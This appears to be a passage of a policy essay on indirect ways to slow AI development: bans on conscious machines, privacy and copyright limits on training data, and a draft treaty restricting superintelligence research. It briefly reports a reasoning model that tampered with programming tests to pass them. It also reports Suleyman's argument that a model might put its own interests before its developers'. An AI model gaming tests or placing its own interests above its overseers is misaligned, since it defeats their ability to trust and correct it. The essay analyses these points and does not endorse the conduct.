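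Under the remaining principles, organisations should proceed in stages, consult outside experts throughout, and share what they learn except for details that would let careless people build conscious systems. They should also avoid overconfident claims for or against machine consciousness. A company would mislead people by training a chatbot to insist that it could not possibly be conscious, or by promising investors a conscious machine. Anyone who comes to believe they have accidentally built a conscious system should generally pause the work and not deploy the system.

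Butlin and Lappas oppose a ban largely because they think developers could create conscious AI by accident while pursuing capability. An influential theory holds that consciousness arises when a "global workspace" makes information available to many parts of the brain at once. The designers of the AI architecture Perceiver built some elements of a workspace without meaning to. Butlin and Lappas argue that stopping the people who study consciousness wouldn't prevent such accidents and would leave nobody able to notice them. With more research, developers might learn which features consciousness requires and leave them out.

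The principles are voluntary, and Butlin and Lappas expect that laws will probably be needed for organisations that ignore them. Both have a stake in the field, since Conscium, a company that studies AI consciousness, funded Butlin's work and employs Lappas. Macao News' *Experts push for responsible development of ‘AI consciousness’* (2025) reports that Conscium also organised an open letter supporting the principles and that more than a hundred people signed it.

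A proposal circulated on an online forum goes further than Metzinger's and would leave consciousness unsolved. Its proponent argues that reliably detecting consciousness would require a detailed theory of how it works, which people could also use to build it. Once someone published the method, anyone could create suffering minds and copy them without limit. The proponent would therefore treat the relevant parts of neuroscience, including some connectomics, as dangerous dual-use research and leave the critical results unpublished. This is differential progress, because it would delay artificial consciousness until people know how to prevent suffering. The proponent puts the chance of conscious digital computers within 50 years below 1%, but thinks the possible harm is large enough to justify the precaution.

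That strategy works only if people must engineer consciousness on purpose. If it can arise by accident, as Butlin and Lappas fear, suppressing the theory removes the best hope of finding out whether it has. Many consciousness scientists want to move faster for this reason. Axel Cleeremans, of the Université Libre de Bruxelles, called the work urgent and warned that creating consciousness, even accidentally, would bring immense ethical challenges, according to the Greek newspaper Ta Nea.

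### Companies and legislatures

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has come closest among industry leaders to endorsing a moratorium. He sees no evidence that today's systems are conscious, but the Los Angeles Times' *If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it* (2026) reports a post in which he called developing conscious AI reckless. If consciousness began to emerge in training, he would call on everyone to stop AI development until they could design consciousness out. Business Today's *‘Stop AI development if….’* reports that he also wants anyone with evidence of consciousness to disclose it at once.

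His reasons go beyond suffering. In a September 2026 essay, published in Mint as *Microsoft AI CEO*, he criticised Anthropic for training its model Claude on a document that leaves the model's moral status open. He argued that a system taught to wonder whether it deserves rights might put its own interests before its developers', even if it felt nothing. Anthropic treats consciousness as an open question. In 2024 it hired a researcher to study "model welfare", and it lets some Claude models end abusive conversations. Neither position requires either company to stop training now.

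Some American state legislators have proposed settling by law whether AI systems are sentient. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare them nonsentient and bar them from legal personhood. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page lists the bill as in committee, with no vote recorded. The Missouri House of Representatives' 2025 bill, *HB 1462*, contains a similar declaration. A state that passed such a bill would find it hard to restrict AI training on the ground that a system might be conscious.

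New York has regulated the appearance of consciousness in chatbots rather than research into artificial consciousness. A law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in October 2026 forbids companion chatbots from producing content that could lead a minor to believe the chatbot "is human, alive, or experiences human emotions", according to Khaleej Times' *New York passes law restricting minors' use of AI chatbots* (2026). A company can comply by changing what its chatbot tells children, so the law should have little effect on research or on the training of more capable models.

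### Two readings of the ban

On a narrow reading, Metzinger's moratorium would stop only projects that set out to build conscious machines or their components. Developers of leading AI systems use little of this work. Suppose it makes up 1% of the neuroscience relevant to AI, which supplies perhaps 3% of AI's progress. In the earlier example of a capability five years away and a two-year lag, ending this work completely would delay AI by about eight hours. If it made up 10%, the delay would be a little over three days.

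The narrow ban could matter more if consciousness makes machines more capable, as some researchers trying to build it believe. But the Perceiver case suggests developers may find the useful parts anyway, without thinking of them as related to consciousness.

A broad reading would forbid training any system that might be conscious. This would restrict AI directly and immediately, rather than through a neighbouring field. Suppose the ban froze the size of the largest training runs while algorithms kept improving at their usual rate. On the earlier estimate, computing power accounts for about 57% of the combined gains from computing and algorithms, so progress would fall to 43% of its former speed. A capability five years away would then take 11.6 years, a delay of more than six and a half years. Given the uncertainty in that estimate, the delay could range from about four to twelve years. It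 could be longer, since researchers need large experiments to find better algorithms, and a strict ban might cover any new system capable enough to matter.

The phrase "knowingly risks" could support either reading, depending on how probable consciousness must be before a developer counts as running a risk. The philosopher David Chalmers has suggested that successors to today's language models have a 25% or greater chance of being conscious by 2033. Jeff Sebo and Robert Long have argued that people should give some AI systems moral consideration by 2030 if there is even a one in a thousand chance that they are conscious. Adam Bradley and Bradford Saad similarly think a system merits moral consideration if it has a non-negligible chance of being a moral patient. A rule with one of these low thresholds would probably cover every leading developer, while one that required consciousness to be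 more likely than not might cover none.

| Rule | Work it would stop now | Likely delay to advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| No research that aims at conscious machines | A few academic and commercial projects | Hours or days |
| No further work once a system is probably conscious | None, until experts accept a test | None at first, then possibly a sudden halt |
| No training of systems with even a small chance of consciousness | Probably all frontier training | Years |

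Developers could shorten the longest of these delays by switching to other designs. In *The Moral Mandate for AI Non-consciousness*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, neuroscientist Erik Hoel proposes that engineers choose designs that the main theories of consciousness would rule out as conscious. If regulators accepted such designs, the ban would slow AI only through the time spent on redesign and any capability the new designs gave up. Developers could also shorten the delay by blocking just one of Metzinger's four conditions.

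### Why inspectors could not enforce it

A regulator applying the broad ban would first have to choose a theory of consciousness. In 2023 Butlin and colleagues drew up fourteen indicators of consciousness from theories in neuroscience. They found no AI system with more than a few of the indicators, but thought engineers could probably build systems with most of them using existing methods. They assumed that the right computation is enough for consciousness. The neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts this and argues that only living things can be conscious. If he is right, a ban on conscious AI would not apply to any system running on ordinary chips.

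Asking an AI system whether it is conscious would not help answer the question. Language models learn from text by people who often describe their inner lives, and companies can train them to affirm consciousness, deny it or express doubt. Hoel mentions that two copies of Claude Opus 5.5 ended up discussing their own consciousness in 85.5% of their conversations. That could be a sign of experience or of training that encouraged the subject.

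The word "knowingly" also gives companies a reason not to find out whether their systems might be conscious. Anthropic says that Claude might be conscious, so it would seem to be running the risk knowingly, whereas a company that dismissed the idea could deny doing so. Butlin and Lappas already worry that a company will ignore signs of consciousness if attending to them would interfere with a product launch, and a ban would make ignoring them even more profitable.

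Inspectors could avoid these problems by measuring something else, such as the computing power used in training. The rule would then be enforceable, but it would be an ordinary limit on AI and would need an institution to run it. In The Hastings Center's *Should Pandora's Brain Be Regulated?*, bioethicist Jonathan Moreno writes that extensive rules govern biological experiments that might accidentally produce a "smart" animal, but that he found none for engineering that might produce a machine with general intelligence. The indirect route was attractive partly because ethics boards already exist, and the broad ban loses that advantage.

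### Sincere reasons and pretexts

Because a ban on conscious machines could stop frontier AI, people who care little about machine suffering may be tempted to support it. Whether this is acceptable depends partly on whether they believe the reason they give. Someone who sincerely fears artificial suffering would support the ban even if it did not delay AI, and would stop supporting it on learning that the systems could not suffer. They may also be glad of the delay, but someone using suffering as a pretext cares only about the delay. Hoel's proposal offers a practical test of sincerity, since a person concerned about suffering should, on that ground, welcome a machine that cannot feel anything, however capable it is.

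Bradley and Saad (2025) state both concerns openly in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*. They argue that common safety measures, such as confining an AI system, monitoring it and altering its goals, could seriously wrong a system that has interests, while leaving it unaligned could endanger humanity. They therefore want developers to delay such systems until the ethical problems are resolved, though they warn that avoiding such systems may be unrealistic. Readers can assess the two halves of this argument separately and accept only one.

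Butlin and Lappas discuss mixed motives in the opposite case, where an organisation building a possibly conscious system also hopes for greater capability. They think this shouldn't disqualify the project but calls for extra care, because the hoped-for benefit may distract people from harm to the system. The same caution applies to a campaigner who wants to slow AI and may too easily overlook what patients or scientists would lose under the restriction.

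There is a serious argument for using pretexts. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick held in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that it may sometimes be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to advocate openly. If a few months' delay would greatly reduce the chance of a catastrophe, a misleading argument for the delay might seem justified. Immanuel Kant held a contrary principle in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if it could succeed only while its aim stayed secret.

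Kant's side is especially strong in the case of ethics review. A review board asks scientists to change an experiment until it meets the board's objections. If the real objection is that the work might speed up AI, no improvement in the treatment of subjects will satisfy the board, and the scientists will waste effort answering a concern that nobody on it holds. Once they discover this, they have reason to doubt the board's sincere objections too, including those that protect patients. Some people already suspect that ethical language is used for other ends. Metzinger served on the European Commission's expert group on AI and reports that it removed artificial suffering and other long-term risks from its guidelines, mainly because industry lobbyists objected. He writes that the industry used "ethics" as an "elegant public decoration" for an investment strategy. People who want to slow AI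 could not fairly make this complaint if they also used ethics to disguise another aim.

The usual reply is that politics depends on coalitions whose members have different reasons, and nobody expects every supporter of a law to list every motive. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that people who disagree about fundamental principles can still agree on a particular outcome. Hunt's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* describes a coalition of AI pioneers, Nobel laureates, faith leaders and others who demanded a ban on superintelligence. Some may fear extinction and others an affront to human dignity, but all of them state openly what they want to stop.

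This reply justifies silence about a further motive, but not stating a reason one doesn't believe. A campaigner who thinks machines might suffer can testify about suffering without mentioning AI timelines, but one who is certain machines can't suffer would deceive legislators by giving the same testimony. The standard for ethics board members is stricter because others gave them their power for a particular purpose. A member who refuses a project in order to slow AI misuses that power, even if the stated objection is true.

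A pretext would also achieve little. The narrow ban would delay AI by a few hours or days, which is hardly worth even a small loss of trust. The broad ban might delay it by years, but AI companies would see at once that it restricted them, and its supporters would have to defend the restriction in public. They can already argue for restricting AI without mentioning consciousness, as Hunt does and as Senator Bernie Sanders has done with a bill to ban superintelligence.

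A coalition based on concerns about consciousness might not last. Suleyman and Metzinger both want nobody to build conscious machines for now, but Microsoft is also working towards superintelligence that humans can control. If engineers could show that such a system felt nothing, Suleyman would have no reason to support a ban on it, and people who want to slow AI would lose an ally.

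## Privacy and copyright limits on training data

AI developers might one day use results from brain research, but they already use text, pictures and code in bulk, and much of this material belongs to or describes somebody. Privacy and copyright law can therefore affect a main input to AI directly and with little lag. Unlike the rules on monkeys and embryos, these limits govern how a developer gets its material and leave it free to do the same research with other material. A judge who objects to a model trained on pirated books may accept the same model trained on books that the developer bought.

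### Consent, copyright and robots.txt

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people, which includes much ordinary web text. Anyone who processes such information needs one of six legal grounds. One is consent, but a developer could hardly ask everyone mentioned on the web, so most rely on another, *legitimate interest*. European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* explains that a company using this ground must define its interest, show that the processing is necessary, and show that the rights of the people concerned do not override that interest. In 2024, the EU's data protection board accepted that legitimate interest can cover AI training, subject to case-by-case assessment.

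Copyright gives authors control over copying, and developers copy works to train on them. American developers usually claim *fair use*, a defence under which a judge weighs the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the harm to the work's market. EU law has an exception for *text and data mining*, the automated analysis of text or data to find patterns. It lets developers copy works they can lawfully access, unless the rights holder has opted out.

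Website owners can also refuse *crawlers*, the programs that collect pages automatically, by listing them in a file named robots.txt. This file has no legal force of its own. *terms.txt* (2026) describes it as a preference signal used as a licensing system, and notes that in August 2025 the internet company Cloudflare caught the AI search company Perplexity using undeclared crawlers on sites that had refused its declared one. A refusal can carry more weight in the EU, where the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting reserved rights.

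### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* lists two grounds: OpenAI had told people too little about its use of their data, and lacked an adequate legal basis for collecting personal data in bulk to train its models. The second ground could have applied to almost any language model.

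OpenAI blocked Italian users. On 11 April, according to Garante privacy's *ChatGPT*, the authority offered to suspend the order if the company met certain conditions by the end of the month. OpenAI added privacy notices and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training, and service resumed on 28 April, about four weeks after the order. The authority did not require OpenAI to retrain any models. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two weeks before the order, stayed available in other countries during the block. In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million, and the company said it would appeal.

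In June 2024, at the Irish regulator's request, Meta paused a plan to train AI models on the public posts of European adults. It began training on them in May 2025, after a German court refused to block the plan. In the meantime, Meta used other data to release two generations of its Llama models.

### American copyright cases

American courts have so far mostly ruled against piracy but not against training itself. Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) summarises two decisions from 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training a language model on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also found fair use, but warned that authors might win a later case by showing that AI output was flooding the market for their books.

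Anthropic settled with the authors in 2025 for $1.5 billion, and a judge gave final approval in July 2026. The *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 per work, before fees, for some 482,000 works. The authors gave up only their claims about Anthropic's past copying, and kept any claims about what its models produce or what it does after 25 August 2025. Several people have appealed, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

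The sum is the largest ever recovered in an American copyright case, but if the AI industry spends $100–200 billion a year on research, as estimated earlier, it spends that much every three to six days. A trial could have cost Anthropic far more, because the law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work, or about $72 billion for the whole list.

In September 2026, the first federal appeals court to rule on AI training sided with the copyright owner. ROSS Intelligence had trained a legal search engine on material derived from the case summaries in Westlaw, a rival product owned by Thomson Reuters. The court found that ROSS had copied the summaries to build a substitute for Westlaw when it could have used the judicial opinions themselves, which are free. According to Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training*, the court also weighed against ROSS the harm to a developing market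 for licensing the summaries as training data.

That last finding could help authors, because any developer that trains without paying arguably damages such a market. But the ROSS product only retrieved existing passages, and the court distinguished it from models that generate new text. According to National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*, no federal appeal was yet pending on whether training a generative model infringes copyright. The consolidated cases against OpenAI are still before a trial judge in New York, where the US Department of Justice has argued that such training is transformative, a point in favour of fair use.

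### Europe loosens its rules

In November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, gave his opinion in the court's first case on generative AI. The Hungarian publisher Like Company had sued Google over its chatbot Gemini. Szpunar thought the questions about training were hypothetical, since nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles, but he answered them anyway. In his view, the copyright exception for text and data mining generally permits training. Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026) gives his main conditions as lawful access and no reservation of rights. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, adds that the exception does not cover plainly illegal sources such as pirate libraries.

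He was stricter about chatbots that fetch a news article and retell it so closely that nobody needs to read the original. That view could cost Google money, but would not prevent it from training a more capable model. The court will rule in the coming months. The opinion does not bind it, but *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (Landauro and Foo, 2026) reports that the court follows most such opinions. Not all national courts have been so favourable to developers. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics that its models had memorised.

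Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, also cautioned that "intellectual property law can only address a small fraction" of AI's implications.

European governments want to relax privacy law too. On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed on a new GDPR article that would expressly let developers process personal data for AI on the ground of legitimate interest. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, called it a "digital expropriation" of Europeans, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. The change is not yet law. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and the final text could differ.

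Governments began to see European privacy law as a burden on their AI industries and proposed removing the part that burdened them. The law may therefore be an unreliable way to slow AI.

### How much text developers have lost

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known count of websites that refuse to supply training data, though it is now more than two years old. It audited about 14,000 web domains behind three open collections of training text, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. The sample combined the collections' largest sources, nearly 4,000 domains, with another 10,000 drawn at random. The audit used archived copies of the sites to track their rules month by month from January 2016 to April 2024.

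In mid-2023, about 1% of the text in these collections came from sites whose robots.txt fully disallowed at least one AI-related crawler. By April 2024 the share had risen to 5–7%. Among the largest sources it rose from under 3% to 20–33%, and among the news sites in that group from 3% to nearly 45%. Terms of service forbade crawling 45% of C4, but most crawlers ignore them.

These shares overstate how much any one company lost, because a site counted as restricted if it disallowed crawlers from any of several organisations. Weighted by amount of text, 25.9% of C4's largest sources disallowed OpenAI's crawlers, compared with 9.8% for Google's AI crawler and 4.1% for Meta's.

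Longpre and colleagues forecast that another 2–4% of the text would become restricted by April 2025. Later counts use different samples, so they do not form a single trend, but they suggest that refusals kept rising while most of the web stayed open. The table takes its January 2025 data from *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025), its data on news sites from *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), and its data on the top million websites from *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025).

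| Date | Sample | Share refusing |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Text in C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma | 5–7% |
| January 2025 | Text in FineWeb-Edu, another open collection | 8% |
| May 2025 | 3,369 reputable news sites | 60.0% refuse at least one AI crawler |
| May 2025 | 710 misinformation sites | 9.1% refuse at least one AI crawler |
| August–September 2025 | Top million websites | 10.6% refuse OpenAI's main crawler |

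When a website owner refuses crawling, the refusal applies only to later visits. Common Crawl, the public archive behind most open collections, obeys robots.txt when it collects a page but keeps what it collected before the owner objected. A company that copied the web in 2022 therefore still has text that a newcomer who respects today's refusals lacks.

### What the missing text was worth

Fan and colleagues came closest to measuring the effect on capability. They trained two language models of 1.5 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One was trained on the whole of FineWeb-Edu, and the other on a version without the 8% that site owners had since closed to AI crawlers. On ten standard tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the first averaged 42.5% and the second 42.8%, which is no real difference. When they also removed 1,158 news publishers,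 the average was 42.6%.

One reason is that websites copy each other. Removing the closed sites cut the proportion of documents sharing a 50-word run with the *New York Times* by only a quarter, because other sites had republished its articles. However, the model trained without the closed sites did worse on facts from tables and lists and on claims designed to mislead it. In another experiment, adding closed medical sites late in training visibly improved medical knowledge.

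The experiment was a better test of how much the quality of the missing text matters than of how much its quantity does. The collection was much larger than either model needed, so both trained on the same amount of text. Frontier developers use far more text and may run short. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the world's stock of usable public text at about 300 trillion tokens, and expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032.

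If the amount of text developers use doubled every year, losing 8% of the stock would make them need a replacement for fresh public text about six weeks sooner. Losing 45%, roughly what they would lose if they obeyed every website's terms of service, would make them need one about ten months sooner. Neither figure measures how long advanced AI would be delayed.

### Replacements for restricted text

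Developers found other ways to get text before they ran out, the simplest of which is to pay for it. News Corp reportedly agreed in 2024 to license its articles to OpenAI for more than $250 million over five years, and Google reportedly pays Reddit about $60 million a year. Anthropic bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them, which Alsup held to be fair use. A used book costs a few dollars, so even ten million of them would cost much less than the settlement.

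Developers can also train on *synthetic data*, which is text generated by an existing model. In *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023), Microsoft researchers trained a small programming model on about 6 billion tokens of filtered code and web text and 1 billion tokens of textbook passages generated by GPT-3.5, and it outperformed several much larger models. Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on each other's output lose the rarer parts of what they had learned, though later work found that mixing in the original human text mostly prevents this. The generating model was itself trained on human text, so developers who use its output benefit indirectly from material that its owners may have closed to training.

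The third replacement, which needs the least human writing, is to give a model mathematics or programming problems, check its answers with a program, and reinforce the reasoning that led to correct ones. DeepSeek used this method on a model that had seen no worked examples beyond its ordinary training text, and the model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model still had to learn language from trillions of tokens first, but developers can use old archives for that stage, and copyright does not cover the fact that an answer is correct.

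People who worry about AI may not welcome this substitution. A model that imitates human writing picks up something of how people behave, whereas a model rewarded only for correct answers may learn to cheat. In 2025 OpenAI researchers reported that a reasoning model in training had learned to pass programming tests by tampering with them. Data limits that pushed developers further towards reward-based training might make AI harder to control without delaying it.

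### How the GDPR affected technology firms

The GDPR took effect in May 2018. Jia, Jin and Wagman compared venture investment in the EU and the United States before and after that date. They found in a 2018 working paper that the number of weekly deals in European technology firms fell by 17.6% relative to American ones, and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%.

Janssen and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of them disappeared when GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps then fell by half. Many of the apps that disappeared had few users, but the researchers estimate that consumers lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps in the long run, mainly because good apps were never built.

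The study closest to AI is *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer and colleagues, 2024), which used records from a large cloud-computing provider. European firms cut the data they stored by 26% and their computing by 15% relative to similar American firms. The researchers calculate that the EU's privacy law had the same effect as a 20% rise in the cost of data.

These are large effects, but two of the three studies compare Europe with the United States, and some of the investment Europe lost may have gone to American firms. None of the studies measures AI capability. If European developers produced 5% of the world's AI progress and their contribution fell by 15%, global progress would slow by 0.75%, and a capability five years away would arrive two weeks late, though American firms might make up the loss.

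### Data limits as a brake on AI

Some campaigners support these limits partly because they might slow AI. PauseAI, which wants to halt the most advanced AI development, has proposed banning training on copyrighted material and gives slower progress towards superintelligence as one reason. Like limits on animal research, such a ban could rely on existing institutions and on allies with no opinion about AI. The objection that the ethical concern is a pretext is weak when a campaigner openly states both that concern and the aim of slowing AI.

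One reply is that the cost falls on the wrong developers. At $3,000 a book, a million books would cost $3 billion, which a leading company could raise and a university could not. Longpre and colleagues warn that website refusals also shut out academic and non-commercial researchers. Google can also offer publishers visibility in search, and Meta has its own users' posts. The GDPR similarly favored large suppliers of web technology, such as advertising and analytics tools. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites and found that sites used 15% fewer suppliers a week after the law took effect, and that the market became 17% more concentrated, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. Both changes had faded by the end of 2018, except in advertising.

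Driving out small developers does not delay advanced AI if the leading developers would have built it first anyway. It might make an agreement to slow down easier to reach, since there would be fewer companies to persuade, but it would also leave fewer outsiders able to check the leaders' safety claims.

Developers can also train their models in another country. Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, explains that copyright law generally applies where the copying happens. Japan and Singapore both have broad exceptions that cover AI training. In 2025, Getty Images, a picture library, dropped the main training claim in its British lawsuit against Stability AI because it had no evidence that the company had trained its model in Britain. According to TechnoLlama's *An end to the input output dichotomy in AI copyright*, Google argued at the hearing in the Like Company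 case that Hungarian law could not apply to training done elsewhere.

The EU tries to close this gap by regulating sales. Under the AI Act, a developer who offers a general-purpose model in Europe must have a policy of respecting reserved rights, and the act's preamble applies this duty even to training in countries with laxer rules. A company that objects could keep its model out of Europe. Meta did so in 2024 with a model that could interpret images, citing the unpredictability of European regulation. Europeans would then get the model late or not at all, and the company would keep developing its successor.

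## A draft treaty that bans AI research and could reach other fields

Copyright and privacy law leave a company free to train its models in another country. In November 2025 four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned about AI, published a draft treaty that would remove that option. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calls on every government to forbid work towards superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The halt might last decades, until people know how to build such a system safely. The researchers accept that governments do not yet have the political will for a halt.

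### Limits on computing power

The draft would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed. Smaller runs above 10²² operations would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. People could keep using existing models.

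Better algorithms would gradually make these limits ineffective. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Today a run of 10²⁴ operations would take 16 H100s about two years. After a little over four years at that rate, the same capability would take 10²² operations, and the same chips could finish in a week without inspectors knowing. Governments would have to monitor ever smaller clusters, and eventually home computers. The draft therefore restricts research too, although Scher and colleagues call this "normally a bad idea".

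### What the research ban covers

Article VIII of the draft lists four kinds of restricted research:

- training methods that would significantly raise the abilities of general-purpose AI towards superintelligence, or greatly reduce the computing power it needs
- ways to train AI on scattered chips outside monitored facilities, or to evade the limits on training
- advances in making AI chips or their components
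- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Research on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, stays legal as long as it does not advance general abilities.

A Research Controls division, with a representative from each member country, would sort restricted research into two classes. Scientists could continue *controlled* research under monitoring. *Prohibited* research would be illegal, and governments could not fund, host, teach or publish it, or let anyone in their territory do so.

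The division could redraw these boundaries as AI changes, and researchers could ask it for a ruling or a revision. In an emergency the director-general could change them immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council at first consists of the United States and China, and either country could veto any change. The boundaries might therefore hardly change in response to a danger that only one government recognised, though they could change quickly if both did.

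### Chips and brains

The chip provisions would restrict physics and engineering as well as computer science. Inspectors can track AI chips only because so few companies can make them. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. A cheap new way of making chips would let a group build a data centre from uncounted chips, and more efficient chips would make the data centre easier to hide by reducing its electricity use.

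Scher and colleagues hope that the research ban will do negligible damage outside AI. That is hardest to believe for research on chip manufacturing. Phones and ordinary computers use processors made by some of the same methods as AI chips, so a ban on research into better methods would slow their improvement too.

Article VIII also covers "other artificial intelligence paradigms". Scher and colleagues' commentary lists connectomics, brain-inspired AI, programs that evolve, and AI built from hand-written rules as examples. They would restrict such research if it seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. People disagree about whether connectomics is dangerous or useful for safety, and the draft doesn't settle this. A laboratory mapping a mouse brain to study disease would probably be exempt. The start-up Flourish would be a more obvious target. Limits on chip clusters might not cover the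 50-watt system it wants to build, since a single H100 chip can draw more than ten times as much power.

An effective treaty would make these other approaches much more important. In the earlier model of two paths, closing the rival path delayed advanced AI by only about three months. If a treaty closed the leading path instead, the rival path, with a 1% chance of success each year, would have an 18% chance of succeeding within 20 years. That would rise to 46% if unemployed AI researchers joined it and tripled its yearly chance. Restricting brain-inspired AI could then remove a large part of the remaining risk.

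### Checking what researchers do

Each country would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in nearby fields and punish violations. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted research, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers and their families could claim asylum. Scher and colleagues think these measures are feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

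Members could also request an inspection at 24 hours' notice. But the Executive Council would have to agree unanimously, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own laboratories. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a similar right without the veto, but none has ever used it.

A secret programme could escape these restrictions. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines 28 ways of checking compliance and cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models took fewer than eight H100s to develop. The draft allows twice that many chips outside monitored facilities, so a group could do such work on legal hardware. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size.

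Scher replies that a secret discovery must still be put to use. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and testing them at scale takes chips that inspectors can find. Under the draft, any training run above 10²² operations could use only methods on an approved list, so inspectors would notice a new one. This would not stop a government with a large secret data centre, which he considers the hardest problem. AI systems that can do research would make it harder still, because a secret project would no longer need to recruit people who might talk.

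### Starting with publication and funding

Scher and colleagues suggest that governments first restrict the publication and funding of dangerous research in their own countries. Most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so they would avoid work that had become disreputable and brought no grants or publications.

This may be true of university researchers, but AI companies don't depend on grants or journals. To reach them, a government would have to make the research itself illegal. Scher informally guesses that a credible ban, perhaps with prison sentences, would cut the effort going into frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its former level, partly because investors would leave.

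### Three precedents

Scher and colleagues cite a precedent for almost every article of the draft treaty, but they say precedents show only that governments can adopt such measures, not that the measures will work.

One of their examples is the American rule on "deemed exports", under which an employer may need a licence to share controlled technology with a foreign employee, even inside the United States. This shows that officials can regulate who learns what within a company. But the rule exempts basic research that scientists intend to publish, and it lets Americans continue the work, whereas a treaty would have to stop them too.

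The cryptography controls are a less encouraging precedent. American law classed encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. Scher and colleagues write that this held back private development and use until 1996. The controls did little to stop the research, however. Academics published the main idea behind modern internet encryption in 1976, and in 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program that soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and never charged him. Meanwhile, his supporters printed the program as a book, because the rules did not cover books.

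In 1996 the government moved commercial encryption to the ordinary export rules, and a federal judge held that program code is speech protected by the First Amendment. Software companies were also complaining that they were losing sales to foreign competitors. The government dropped most of the remaining controls in January 2000, before the Supreme Court had considered whether code is protected speech. An American ban on publishing AI methods could face the same First Amendment challenge, and a treaty cannot override the Constitution. To comply with the export controls, companies had also built deliberately weak encryption, and in 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted it, which exposed their users to attack.

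The most encouraging example is recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other leading scientists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments. The following February about 140 people met at Asilomar, in California, and replaced most of the pause with rules. Scientists would match their precautions to the danger, using sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and would not do a few experiments, such as cloning genes for powerful toxins. In 1976 the NIH made similar guidelines a condition of its grants. It began relaxing them within three years, when the feared accidents did not happen.

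Even these rules led some scientists to move their work or change their methods. In 1978 several groups were competing to make human insulin in bacteria, and the guidelines were much stricter about natural human genes than about synthetic ones. A Harvard team took its experiment to a high-security laboratory in Britain. Scientists working with the company Genentech built the gene chemically and succeeded first.

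Asilomar asked biologists to wait less than a year and then work more carefully. The treaty would require AI researchers to give up their main aim for decades, and a sealed lab can't contain an algorithm once people know it. I think mirror life is a closer parallel, since scientists in that field propose to abandon the goal itself, though they have much less to lose.

### Freedom, vagueness and safety research

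A ban that extends to teaching and publishing seriously restricts free inquiry. Scher warns that a government could use the monitoring tools to suppress dissent or legitimate science. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse for freedom, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence could give one to ten people unrivalled power. This reply will persuade only readers who think superintelligence is fairly near, since someone who expects it in a century would be accepting surveillance now to prevent a distant danger.

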